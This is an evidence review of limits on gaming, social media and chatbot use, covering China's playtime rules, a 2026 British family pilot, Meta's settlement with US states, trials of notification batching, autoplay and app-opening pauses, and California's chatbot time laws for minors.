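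In November 2019, the Chinese government limited under-18s to 90 minutes of gaming a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. David Zendle, Catherine Flick and colleagues tested the effect in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023), using automatic records of more than 7 billion hours of play in China from before and after the rules took effect. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. After the rules took effect, an account was about 14% more likely to show heavy play in a given week than before.

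The records came from the games themselves, so the study did not depend on anyone's memory or honesty, and with so much data the result is not due to chance. But the records did not show players' ages. If minors made up a tenth of heavy players and half of them stopped, heavy play would fall by only 5 per cent overall, and a modest rise among adults would hide that drop. The study also had no comparison group unaffected by the rules, so it cannot separate their effect from that of new games or the time of year. It shows that the 2019 rules did not visibly reduce overall heavy play in the games it covered, but not that they failed to reduce it among children.

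The government sharply tightened the limits in September 2021 and has since allowed minors to play online games only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays, or three hours in a normal week. Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7 per cent of the time spent on its games in China that month, down from 6.4 per cent a year earlier.

That is a large drop, but Tencent's figure counts an hour that a child plays on a grandmother's account as the grandmother's. Tencent knew about this and had begun to use face recognition on some adult accounts that were active at night. Surveys give some idea of how much play the figure missed. China's game industry association reported in 2022 that more than 75 per cent of young players spent less than three hours a week on games. Niko Partners, a market research firm, found that year that 29 per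 cent still played more than that. The two surveys suggest that roughly a quarter of young players exceeded the legal maximum.

The association and Tencent both wanted to show the government that the industry was complying, and none of these figures comes from a controlled study. Still, such a large fall on minors' own accounts is hard to explain without the rules, so the 2021 limits probably cut many children's playing time. Data on playing time don't show whether those children slept more or just watched short videos instead.

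### The British pilot

In spring 2026, the British government paid the research company Savanta to find out how families coped with three kinds of limit on social media. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes interviews with 309 households, each with a child aged 13 to 17, before a one-month trial in May, and with all but two of them afterward.

One group limited each app to 15 minutes a day, another blocked social media from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and a third deleted the apps altogether. A fourth group changed nothing. Parents set the limits with the phone's built-in controls. The rules covered Snapchat, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, X and Reddit, but not WhatsApp, iMessage or YouTube.

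Recruiters explained all four options, then placed each household in the group it felt most comfortable with, so the groups differed from the start. For instance, many of the parents who removed the apps already used parental controls, and some held strong views about the harm social media does. Some families later decided they could not manage their restriction and followed another group's rules.

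The qualitative study relied on interviews and did not try to measure the size of any effect. Savanta did not monitor the phones or record anyone's sleep. The table summarizes what families reported.

| Group | Followed the rule fully / mostly / not at all | Sleep | Concentration | Social costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes per app | 32 / 28 / 15 households | Better for some, but others moved to television or games at night | Easier revision, though the timer could be a distraction | Conversations cut off halfway, constant requests for more time |
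| 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. curfew | 53 / 23 / 5 | The most consistent improvement | Often better the next day, after more sleep | Missed late-evening group chats |
| Apps removed | 51 / 19 / 3 | Often better, but less so if phones already stayed out of the bedroom | The clearest improvement | The greatest loss of contact with friends |
| No change | No rule to follow | Late-night scrolling and tiredness usually continued | Occasional improvement when teenagers cut down by themselves | None from the study |

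Only 43 per cent of households kept fully to the 15-minute limit, compared with 65 per cent for the curfew and 70 per cent for removal. Families who thought they could not enforce removal had often left that group before the month began, so the higher figure does not show that removal was the easiest rule to keep. Those who stayed widely considered it too extreme for the long term. Of the three rules, families were most likely to continue the curfew voluntarily.

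One reason is that the curfew needed little attention. Once a parent had set it up, the phone applied it every night, and in many homes it matched an existing bedtime rule. The 15-minute limit led to an argument whenever time ran out. Parents granted extra minutes for homework or a social event and then forgot to restore the limit. Some had also set it up wrongly, so their children got 15 minutes for all the apps together.

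One advantage of the short limit was that it made teenagers notice how they spent their time, and many saved their minutes for messaging friends instead of scrolling. One 15-year-old was astonished when the phone locked after what had felt like seconds. The curfew had less effect on daytime habits. A 13-year-old told the researchers, "I'm just not using it at night, that's it really."

Many teenagers in the curfew group used social media more just before 9 p.m. and caught up on messages in the morning. Several felt a strong urge to check their phones as soon as the block ended. The curfew may have improved their sleep without giving them more control over their use. Better sleep is a good reason for a curfew, but it is a different goal from reducing compulsion.

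Some teenagers whose social media apps were removed for a month found that they needed them less than they had thought, and a 13-year-old felt "a lot calmer" without them. Others felt cut off the whole time. Many had no phone numbers for friends they knew through Snapchat, so they lost those contacts when the app was deleted. Some were so embarrassed that they told friends they were grounded.

A restriction could also be hard on teenagers who used their phones to cope. A 17-year-old in the curfew group, who struggled with mental health, described the phone as an escape from thoughts that were most active at night. Such cases were uncommon in the study, but they matter because a rule that applies to everyone would also apply to these teenagers.

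These social drawbacks might be smaller under a national law. The teenagers in the pilot were often the only ones among their friends with a restriction, so the group chat went on without them. If everyone had the same curfew, they would miss less. Many participants said a universal rule would be fairer, although older teenagers objected to having the same rules as 13-year-olds.

The trial's timing and design make the reported benefits harder to interpret. The month fell in exam season, when many teenagers were trying to concentrate anyway, and included a week-long school holiday with good weather. Families received up to £100 for taking part, including £20 for completing the trial. They knew what the government hoped to learn, and British media were covering the debate about a social media ban heavily.

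Independent scientists responded cautiously in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new policies announced on social media curfews*. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, called the pilot a feasibility study. He said it showed that families can live with restrictions and that curfews were the most workable, but could not show that restrictions caused better sleep. He also said that it had no control group. The pilot did include 78 households that made no changes, but they had preferred to carry on as usual, so comparing them with the others cannot isolate the effect of a limit. Pete Etchells, a psychologist at Bath Spa University, described the pilot as one piece of the puzzle and wanted children to have more say in such policies.

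A much better test, the IRL Trial, is under way in Bradford, in northern England. The research programme Born in Bradford and the University of Cambridge are randomly assigning which groups of pupils get limits on social media. Whole school classes take part together, so a pupil with a limit will not be the only one missing from the group chat. No results have been reported yet.

### A curfew that teenagers can switch off

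The UK government's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) sets out a ban on social media for under-16s and default restrictions for 16- and 17-year-olds, both announced in June 2026. Nine in ten parents who responded to the government's consultation supported the ban. The government announced it before Savanta had finished its second round of interviews, so the ban cannot have rested on the pilot's full results.

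The details for older teenagers followed on 15 July, the day after Savanta's report came out. Social media apps would be off by default for 16- and 17-year-olds from midnight to 6 a.m., and videos would no longer play one after another automatically. Teenagers could change both settings themselves. According to ABC News' *UK unveils plans for social media curfew for older teens* (2026), the plans still needed legislation, and the government expected the ban for younger children to start in spring 2027.

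This curfew is much weaker than the one in the pilot. It starts three hours later and ends an hour earlier, and the teenager controls it instead of a parent. Someone who usually scrolls until 11.30 p.m. would not notice it. Laura Trott of the opposition Conservatives said that curfews teenagers "can simply switch off won't achieve anything".

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for online safety, replied that it was a disservice to teenagers to assume that they would all do so. He said that when some platforms introduced similar defaults, more than 90 per cent of teenagers told the government that they had kept them. But people have no reason to turn off a curfew that does not affect them. If one teenager in ten regularly uses social media after midnight and all of them switch the curfew off, 90 per cent will have kept it without any change in late-night use. A more useful figure would be the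 share of teenagers previously online at that hour who kept the curfew on.

Narayan also cited the pilot as evidence that restrictions reduced overnight use and helped sleep and concentration, but the pilot's evidence for this is only what families said about a stricter rule. A default that is easy to override could still help teenagers who want to stop and need only a nudge. Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, welcomed the plan because many young people want to cut down and find it hard. But as with TikTok's prompt, those who find it hardest to stop may be the first to override the default.

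### Meta's settlement with the states

The limits that Meta accepted in August 2026 are harder to get around. The company was on trial in California, where states accused it of hooking young people on its apps and misleading the public about the risks. It settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026). Early news reports of 48 states seem to include the District. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

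Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement on 26 August, the day the parties filed it, and it took effect the next day. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) describes the terms in detail. The agreement is binding, but Meta has about six months to introduce the main changes, so teenagers may not see the time limit and night block until late February 2027.

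By default, under-18s will get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and neither app will show them posts or videos between midnight and 6 a.m. A teenager can loosen these limits only with a parent's approval. The agreement also requires a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and longer or more prominent pauses after 60 minutes and again after 90 minutes of use in a day.

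Some of the terms address problems that families had in the British pilot. A parent who relaxes a limit must choose whether the change lasts for the day, a week, 30 days or until further notice, so an exception for a birthday can expire without anyone having to remember to restore the limit. Messages do not count towards the two hours and still work at night, which should prevent many of the cut-off conversations. When time runs out, Meta is not allowed to suggest that the teenager switch to messaging or to another of its apps.

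Videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the limit, so a teenager who has used up two hours of short clips can go on to watch long ones. The legal newspaper Daily Journal reported that the judge worried about ways around the parental controls, and about teenagers whose parents cannot or will not monitor their accounts. For those teenagers, the default would stay in place unless they found a way around it, and no parent would grant them a sensible exception. The judge nevertheless declined to prolong such a complicated case "for a tweak".

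A settlement can also go further than a law might. Jackson reports that some observers doubt that courts would have upheld the same terms under the US Constitution if a legislature or a judge had imposed them. Because Meta agreed to the terms, they apply without a court having to decide that question, but other companies have not agreed to them.

### Where the time goes

Every limit described here can be evaded. Korean children used their parents' registration numbers, and Chinese children used adults' accounts. In the British pilot, teenagers switched to old phones, tablets and laptops, or opened the blocked apps in a web browser. Some parents then confiscated the spare devices or moved laptops into the living room, so a simple rule took a good deal of work to enforce.

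Even when everyone obeys a limit, they can replace the restricted app with something else. Across the pilot's three restricted groups, the most common replacement for social media was another screen, such as YouTube, television or a game. One parent had expected deleted apps to mean less time on the phone, but found that the time "just transferred to other places". Some participants took up drawing, reading or walks, and those who already had a sport or a club found the month easier. Because Savanta did not log anyone's use, nobody knows how much of the saved time went to each activity. Allcott and colleagues did log adults' phone use, and found that when people set their own caps, most of the saved time went to other apps and devices.

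Some substitution is harmless or even useful. A teenager who watches a film with the family instead of scrolling alone in bed has not reduced screen time but may well be better off. But substitution defeats the purpose when the new activity is just as compelling as the old one, such as another feed of short videos.

Meta itself makes this argument in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), saying that when teenagers meet a restriction on one app, "they simply move to another". It calls on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. Meta has an obvious interest in this, since it would lose young users to competitors that have no limits, but independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion.

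Lauren Hale of Stony Brook University and two colleagues applied the settlement's rules to past records of teenagers' app use from a large US study of brain development. *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (Spangler, 2026) reports their results, which appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in November. Facebook and Instagram accounted for only 19.7 per cent of the time these teenagers spent on the five largest platforms.

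| Rule | Meta's two apps | All five platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who would reach the two-hour limit | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Time blocked by the limit on heavy-use days | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Users whom the midnight to 6 a.m. block would affect | 77.8% | 88.3% |
| Time blocked on those late nights | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |

More than nine in ten of these teenagers would never reach the two-hour limit on Meta's apps. The night block would affect far more of them, but remove only ten minutes of use on the nights it affected them. Hale calls the estimates "an outer limit". They assume that every teenager obeys and that nobody makes up for lost time by using the apps earlier in the day, though many did so in the British pilot.

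The limits were not in force when the study collected its data, so the calculation does not measure whether anyone switched apps. The teenagers already spent four-fifths of their time on these platforms outside Meta's apps, which shows how much room there is for substitution. Hale says the impact "won't be realized fully" unless the other big companies agree to the same rules.

Even the benefit for sleep is uncertain. In another paper, published in October, Hale and colleagues found that when young people used their phones more than usual at night, they fell asleep over an hour later and slept over 20 minutes less. Comparing each person's own nights rules out some explanations, such as heavy users being worse sleepers, but people may still pick up the phone because they cannot sleep. If that is common, blocking ten or even 37 minutes of social media will gain them less sleep than these figures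 would suggest.

The settlement gives the states a financial reason to seek similar restrictions on rival companies. PPC Land puts the guaranteed payments at about $12.2 billion. A further $5 billion depends largely on whether Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube become subject to equivalent limits and age checks, through agreements, new laws or voluntary measures that an auditor has certified. At least some of those companies must also pay comparable sums. The judge questioned how likely this was, since the other companies were not part of the case. The states' lawyers pointed to lawsuits and bills that could force those companies to follow.

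If the rivals join, Meta's own limits tighten to 60 minutes a day for each app and a night block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. If they don't, the original limits last only five years. The longer night block would cover the hours when many teenagers are awake, which makes it more promising for sleep than a block that starts at midnight.

The daily limits would still differ from what Hale's team tested. The 63.1 per cent in their results is for two hours across all five platforms combined. Under the settlement's stricter phase, a teenager could spend an hour on each platform, or five hours in total. A shared allowance would require the companies to exchange data about each child's use, or Apple and Google to count the minutes on the phone. Phones can already do this if a parent sets it up, but they would miss time spent on a laptop or a friend's phone.

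New apps can join the list of rivals once they have enough young users, but the agreement excludes products that are mainly messaging services, video games or AI chatbots. A teenager who runs out of time on Instagram could therefore spend the rest of the evening on a companion app, which the settlement would not require to adopt the same limits, however popular it became.

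## Trials of notification limits, autoplay and other default settings

Caps and curfews restrict how long or when people can use an app. Other measures instead change the cues that prompt use, such as alerts, autoplay of the next episode or icons that open an app instantly. If much heavy use is habit, weakening these cues should reduce it without anyone having to obey a limit. Trials support this much better for some cues than for others.

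### Notifications in batches, or none at all

Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, randomly assigned 237 smartphone owners in India, most of them employed men, to get notifications as usual, in a batch every hour, in three batches a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.) or not at all. After a normal week, an app controlled the notifications on each phone for two weeks. Everyone could still open any app to look for messages.

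| Delivery | Phone unlocks a day | Feeling in control of the phone (1 to 7) | Anxiety (1 to 7) | Using the phone more than intended (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As usual | 57 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Every hour | 50 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Three times a day | 37 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Never | 46 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

Delivering notifications in three batches a day worked best. People in that group unlocked their phones 20 fewer times than those with normal delivery, and they felt less stressed and more productive. Removing notifications altogether brought few of these benefits and made people more anxious, apparently because they worried about missing something. The three-batch group also felt they were missing important notifications, but their anxiety did not rise significantly, perhaps because they knew when the next batch would come.

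The long gaps between three daily batches of notifications may have mattered more than the regularity of delivery, because hourly batches are just as predictable and changed almost nothing. Predictability may still have contributed. *Citizens Versus the Internet*, a review of ways to cope with digital distraction, recommends set times for messages because fixed-interval schedules produce the least checking.

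Some of the benefits may also be due to chance. The researchers compared three groups with normal delivery on 28 measures and did not correct for making 84 comparisons. About four would reach the usual threshold for significance even if the batches had no effect. Another 108 people answered too few surveys to be included, though similar shares dropped out of each group.

Batching notifications made phones less disruptive but did not help people limit their use. None of the schedules changed how often people used their phones more than they wanted to (last column of the table), which is the measure most relevant to compulsive use. Scores on a smartphone addiction scale did not change either.

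The results of a later trial with 205 people were even less encouraging. One group switched off notifications for a week, while phone logs recorded everyone's behaviour. This had no effect on how often people checked their phones or how long they used them. It did not make participants feel more in control or less distracted, and it increased their fear of missing out. The only improvement was that checking felt less automatic.

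### Why people check without an alert

Boredom, a pause in a conversation or the end of a difficult task can prompt people to check their phones as effectively as an alert can, and no setting can switch these off. In 2021, the psychologists Maxi Heitmayer and Saadi Lahlou reported on 37 people who had worn small cameras during their daily lives. They found that 89 per cent of phone uses began without a notification. If that is typical, removing every alert could prevent at most 11 in 100 uses, and probably fewer, because people would have picked up the phone some of those times anyway.

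Removing alerts may even create new reasons to check. People with notifications on can take silence to mean that nobody has written, but once they turn them off, they have to look to find out. Their checking is then rewarded at unpredictable times, on a variable-interval schedule, which may be what people who silence their phones are trying to escape.

Notifications can still increase the use of a particular app. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022), a paper on statistical methods, reanalyses an experiment in which Netflix varied whether about 2,000 members received a push message each day, for example about a newly released show. The messages clearly increased engagement, with a detectable effect by the fourth day. This is compatible with the null result for disabling notifications. A message about a new series gives people a new reason to open Netflix, but the time they spend there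 may replace time on YouTube, leaving their total screen time unchanged.

Most alerts probably cause far fewer visits than their click rates suggest. Suppose an app alerts 100 people and 30 tap the message, but 25 of them would have opened the app within the hour anyway. The click rate is 30 per cent, but the alert caused only five visits. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram sent far fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement, after it began selecting them by their estimated causal effect instead of the chance of a click. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that Instagram sent fewer still after engineers made the notifications less repetitive, and that people clicked on a larger share of them.

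In a year-long test on Facebook, Meta found that sending fewer notifications lowered app use at first but later raised it. People may have started to take notice of alerts again once most were worth reading. A rule that limits notifications could therefore interrupt users less without reducing their app use, and a company might even gain from it.

### Switching off autoplay

Autoplay removes a natural stopping point. When an episode ends on Netflix, the next one starts after five seconds unless the viewer stops it. With autoplay off, the button for the next episode still appears, but the episode doesn't start until the viewer presses it.

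*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) measured how turning off autoplay affected viewing among 76 American adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never disabled the feature. Half of them, chosen at random, turned it off for 10 to 17 days. A browser extension checked the setting, which applied to every device on the account, including televisions. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave them to the researchers, so the results did not depend on memory.

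In the six months before the experiment, participants watched about 50 minutes a day, in sessions averaging 56 minutes. Those who switched autoplay off watched 21 minutes less a day than the group that kept it on. Their sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter, and they took 24 seconds longer between episodes. The time between sessions did not change significantly.

Daily viewing rose in both groups during the study, perhaps because taking part made people think about Netflix. It rose less in the group without autoplay, so the 21-minute figure is not a drop from that group's earlier viewing. The result for sessions is easier to interpret, because sessions stayed about the same length in the control group and became clearly shorter in the group without autoplay.

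A 24-second pause can shorten viewing by 17 minutes because it comes between episodes. With autoplay off, viewers have to decide to continue rather than decide to stop. One participant noticed they were on their third episode from having to reach for the remote a third time. Another often did not start the next episode if they were busy cleaning.

The trial was small and short, and the researchers removed some people who had not switched autoplay off as instructed. Their comparison with earlier viewing used 164 periods of 11 days, but these overlapped almost completely. Six months contain only about 16 separate periods of that length, so the estimates are less certain than they would be with 164 separate periods. The records covered only Netflix, and participants may have spent some of the saved time on other video services.

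Before the experiment began, 95 per cent of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84 per cent thought they watched a reasonable amount. Autoplay evidently lengthened the sessions of people who did not think they had a problem. The experiment does not show that autoplay causes compulsive viewing. It also does not show whether switching autoplay off would help someone who regularly watches until three in the morning, since that person may press the button to play the next episode every time.

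### A pause before the app opens

Designers can put a small obstacle between a cue and the habit instead of removing the cue. The best-studied example is one sec, a commercial app that interrupts people when they open an app they have chosen to restrict. By default, it shows a six-second breathing exercise, then the person's recent use of the restricted app and buttons to continue or leave.

Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. When the app interrupted their attempts to open restricted apps, they turned back 36 per cent of the time. The number of attempts also fell by 37 per cent from the first week. Together, these two effects imply a reduction in actual openings of about 60 per cent, close to the researchers' own figure of 57 per cent.

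An online experiment with 500 people separated the effects of three parts of the interruption: a delay, a message asking participants to reflect, and a button to dismiss the short social media video they were offered. The dismiss button had the strongest effect. The delay also helped, but the message did not.

The 57 per cent figure was measured without a control group. People usually install such an app when they are fed up with their phone use, so their use might have fallen anyway. The figure also counts how often people opened apps rather than how long they used them, and someone who opens Instagram half as often may stay longer each time or use it in a browser instead. The researchers also have a commercial connection to the app. Riedel developed it, and one sec lists Grüning as its lead scientist.

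Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, examined whether the effect lasts. They analysed 1.3 million interruptions from 1,039 existing users, who had used one sec for an average of 13 weeks. Attempts to open restricted apps fell steeply at first and then levelled off. People abandoned 33 per cent of attempts overall, but this share also declined over time.

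There are two plausible explanations for that decline. Some users said they no longer opened apps absent-mindedly, so when they did open one, they had a purpose and continued. Others had got used to waiting. "It doesn't stop me as much as it did," one wrote. Both groups press the same button, so the logs look the same in either case.

About 27 per cent of users took at least one break of more than two days from the app one sec. They tried to open their restricted apps increasingly often in the hours before a break. Many also tried often when they returned, but the number of attempts soon fell. The pause that one sec imposes therefore seems to work while it is in place, but not to break the habit. Users joined the study through a banner inside the app, so it missed anyone who had already deleted it.

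*Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), by the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, reports a six-week randomized field experiment with 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17, covering more than 1.2 million interactions with social media. Small pauses that made participants aware of their screen time significantly reduced their use, particularly during school hours, and left them more time to sleep. The teenagers did not feel that they were missing out or that the apps had become worse to use.

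The pattern suggests that the pauses interrupted habits. Teenagers often open an app during a lesson without much thought, whereas they usually have a purpose when they chat with friends in the evening. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a research paper on the same experiment, describes the pauses as intended to make opening an app a decision again.

Obstacles can also come later in a session. In a three-week trial with 70 iPhone users, an app called Wellspent showed a full-screen message when people passed a time limit they had set for a single session. According to *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, the app reduced time on the social media apps participants found most problematic and improved their scores for problematic smartphone use. It did not significantly improve problematic social media use or confidence in their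 ability to control it. This kind of message also depends on the limit the user sets, because it never appears if the limit is too generous, and people abandon the app if the limit is too strict.

Another approach makes the phone slightly awkward to use by interfering with taps and swipes. In a five-week experiment, 42 people tried both this and a conventional lockout after a set time. The interference reduced use of the chosen apps by about 16 per cent more than the lockout did, and people accepted it more readily. Friction can therefore be more effective than a block if the block annoys people so much that they switch it off.

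### Several small changes at once

Each of these changes deals with one part of a habit, so combining them might achieve more. In two studies, researchers offered young adults in Montreal ten small changes, including fewer notifications, a grey screen and keeping the phone out of reach at night. Participants chose which ones to adopt and how strictly to follow them.

The first study had 51 participants and no control group. Over two weeks, their daily screen time fell from 4.7 to 3.4 hours. Their average score on a smartphone addiction scale that runs from 10 to 60 fell from 35 to 28, and the share above the high-risk threshold fell from 67 to 35 per cent.

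The second study is more informative because it randomly assigned some people only to track their screen time. After two weeks, that group had cut its phone use by 11 minutes a day, compared with 57 minutes in the group with the ten changes. Addiction scores fell by 0.6 points with tracking alone and by 5.5 points with the changes. Sleep quality improved only in the group with the changes, but symptoms of depression fell by similar amounts in both groups, which suggests that something other than the changes was responsible.

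The improvement in addiction scores lasted for at least six weeks. By then the payments had stopped, but participants still followed between five and six of the ten changes on average. Many of the changes, such as silencing the phone, had to be made only once, so keeping them required little self-control.

However, the comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers analysed only 70 of the 82 people they had recruited, and excluded four who had not followed enough of the changes, which probably makes the result look better than it was. The groups also started with different amounts of screen time. Only the last 44 participants answered the full set of questionnaires again at six weeks.

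It is also unclear which changes caused the improvement. In an exploratory analysis, reducing notifications was among the best predictors of improvement, which seems to contradict the trial in which switching them off had no effect. But participants chose their own changes, and those who silenced their phones most thoroughly may have been the most determined to cut down. Switching off notifications might also help more when other prompts to use the phone are removed too.

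*Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction* (2023) compared a grey screen with self-set time limits and with tracking alone in a field experiment with 112 people. The grey screen reduced measured screen time immediately, while the time limits had a smaller and more gradual effect. But many people dislike a grey screen. In the first Montreal study, only 38 per cent kept to it, one of the lowest rates for any of the ten changes.

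Mild reminders have been less effective. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* reports a week-long experiment that tested features already built into iPhones on 17 people. Screen time did not fall significantly, and old habits began to return after a few days. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a real benefit, but the return of old habits is consistent with the results for dismissible break reminders.

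### Which changes work best

The trials measured different outcomes over different periods, so any ranking by effect is rough. This table starts with the change that appears to have the largest effect.

| Change | Effect on use | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pause with an easy way out | 57 per cent fewer app openings after six weeks | Fairly good: the figure has no control group, but a randomized trial with 269 teenagers also found less use |
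| Several changes at once | 46 minutes less phone use a day than with tracking alone | Limited: one randomized comparison of 70 young adults |
| Autoplay off | 21 minutes less Netflix a day than with autoplay on | Limited: one randomized trial with 76 adults |
| Grey screen | Immediate fall in screen time | Limited: one randomized trial with 112 people, and many dislike the change |
| Notifications three times a day | 20 fewer phone unlocks a day | Limited: one randomized trial with 237 people and many outcomes |
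| All notifications off | No clear change in checking or screen time | Fairly good: two randomized trials agree |

Ranking the findings by strength of evidence gives a different order. One of the most secure is that switching off all notifications does little. Two trials in different countries recorded people's behaviour automatically, and neither found a clear reduction. The evidence on pauses comes next, since the randomized Danish result and the much longer records from the one sec app agree. Everything else in the table rests mainly on a single small trial.

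The ranking would change again if the aim were to reduce compulsive use. The combined changes had the best direct result, with addiction scores falling more than in a control group, although participants knew they were making the changes and this may have influenced their answers. Receiving notifications in batches made people feel more in control but did not change their addiction scores. The autoplay trial did not measure compulsion.

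These methods are popular, but relatively few studies have tested them. *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse*, a review of 32 studies, found that ten used self-monitoring, six used nudges and only five used friction. Self-monitoring, the most studied of the three, shows people their own screen time, which achieved little by itself in the Montreal trial.

### Who keeps a default setting

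An effective setting helps only the people who have it switched on. If a setting saves 20 minutes a day and 2 per cent of users choose it, average use falls by 24 seconds a day. If it is on by default and 90 per cent keep it, average use could fall by 18 minutes. The 18-minute figure is optimistic, because people who choose a restriction usually want it to work, and those who receive it by default may not.

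The difference in uptake is real, though. At one point fewer than 2 per cent of teenagers used Instagram's optional break reminder. Uptake is similarly low for parental controls that families have to set up themselves. In January 2024, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a US Senate committee that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million teenage users in the United States had accounts linked to a parent's through Family Center, which is about 2 per cent.

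Protective settings are much more likely to stay on if they are on from the start. In September 2024, Instagram began moving teenagers into accounts with stricter defaults, including private profiles and silent notifications at night. Those under 16 need a parent's permission to relax the settings, while 16- and 17-year-olds can do so themselves. Meta said in April 2025 that 97 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions.

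That is only a little higher than the 90 per cent or more that the British government reported for defaults teenagers could change themselves. The two figures suggest that most teenagers keep a default even when they are free to change it. They cover different platforms and settings, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of requiring a parent's permission.

Only some of the people who keep a default setting have decided that they want it. Changing it takes effort, and many people do not know the setting exists. Others assume the company chose a sensible option, or never notice the setting because it does not affect them.

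The autoplay experiment provides unusual evidence of this inertia because participants had to live with the opposite setting. All of them had left autoplay on before the study, although 62 per cent said they did not like content to continue automatically. After up to 17 days without it, about half planned to turn it back on, a third planned to leave it off and 13 per cent were undecided. For that third, at least, the original setting had probably not reflected a firm preference. The researchers did not check whether people followed through on their plans.

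Users of one sec may also have stayed close to its defaults, even though they had chosen to install the app. Haliburton and colleagues found that 90 per cent had used the standard breathing exercise at least once, and 90 per cent the standard six-second delay. These figures are limited evidence of inertia, because they include anyone who tried a default on the first day and changed it on the second. Participants encountered an average of 28 different combinations of app, exercise and delay, so many of them clearly experimented.

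Requiring a parent's approval probably matters most for the few teenagers who would otherwise switch a setting off. Suppose again that only ten teenagers in 100 use an app late at night, and that all ten would switch off a night-time block. If only three get a parent's permission to do so, 97 per cent keep the block instead of 90, and up to seven teenagers use the app less late at night. That rise of seven percentage points can account for the rule's whole benefit.

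When parents control a setting, a high retention rate does not show that teenagers accept or obey it. Meta can count only the accounts it has identified as belonging to teenagers, which leaves out a 14-year-old who registered as an adult. Some teenagers may also keep the restricted account and use another one at night. TikTok's default cap can likewise remain on while users get past it with a passcode.

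A trial could separate these effects by randomly assigning teenagers to a setting that is off, on but changeable, or on unless a parent agrees to change it. It would need to record each teenager's use across accounts and report results separately for those who already used the app heavily at night. Adults can make their own restrictions harder to undo on impulse by choosing settings that delay any loosening until the next day.

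## Time and design rules for chatbots, matched to the evidence

American legislators have begun to regulate chatbots with hardly any trials of chatbot limits to guide them. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission. The commission found little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. It recommended legislation anyway, because some users had suffered extreme harm and because a law could make companies release information that researchers lack.

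Many of these laws have special rules for minors. Some provisions limit time, and others restrict what a chatbot may write.

### California's reminder and its replacement

California's *SB 243* took effect in January 2026. If a company knows that a user of its companion chatbot is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

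The enacted law omits the early version's rule against unpredictable rewards. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026), which covers three states, shows that the law has no rules on engagement. Justine Gluck works at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit. CalMatters (2025) reported that child safety groups that had backed the bill turned against it after the amendments, while a tech industry group that had opposed it dropped its opposition.

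Few users would ever see a three-hour reminder, since more than 90 per cent of the adults in Liu and colleagues' survey kept their sessions under an hour. If one session in ten lasts longer than an hour, and the chance of stopping is the same in every hour, then one in 100 lasts over two hours and one in 1,000 over three. A person who chats once a day would then see the reminder about once in three years.

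Heavy users would see the reminder more often. If half of all sessions on Chai last at least 90 minutes, which would fit its founder's account of a typical session, a quarter would reach three hours under the same assumption. But people who chat often and briefly don't see it. A teenager who opens an app eight times a day for half an hour each time spends four hours on it without seeing the reminder. Gluck also points out that the law is unclear about how long a pause must be to restart the count.

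Adam's Law replaces the reminder with limits that take effect without the child's cooperation. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires four default settings for under-18s from 1 July 2027:

- A session cap of one hour of continuous use.
- A daily cap of two hours, counted across all the companion chatbots that one company controls.
- No push notifications.
- No persistent memory, which means that the chatbot may not use earlier conversations in later ones. For 16- and 17-year-olds, a company may leave memory on if it has effective safeguards against the chatbot becoming less safe.

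Only a parent can change these settings, so they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. Parents of under-16s must also be able to turn off access altogether. A company that breaks the law faces penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child, or $15,000 if it did so intentionally.

The law probably applies to some general assistants as well as companion apps, because it covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). A company must either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. Under the second option, the two-hour cap also applies to adults until the company knows they are adults.

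The caps are looser than they appear. The law does not define how long a break between sessions must last, so a company might let a teenager return after five minutes. A teenager who uses the whole daily allowance has to pause only once before it runs out. Because the two-hour limit applies to each company separately, a teenager with accounts at three companies can use their chatbots for six hours a day.

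Adam's Law repeals the three-hour reminder when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the new defaults start six months later. From January to June, California will apparently require no break reminder for minors.

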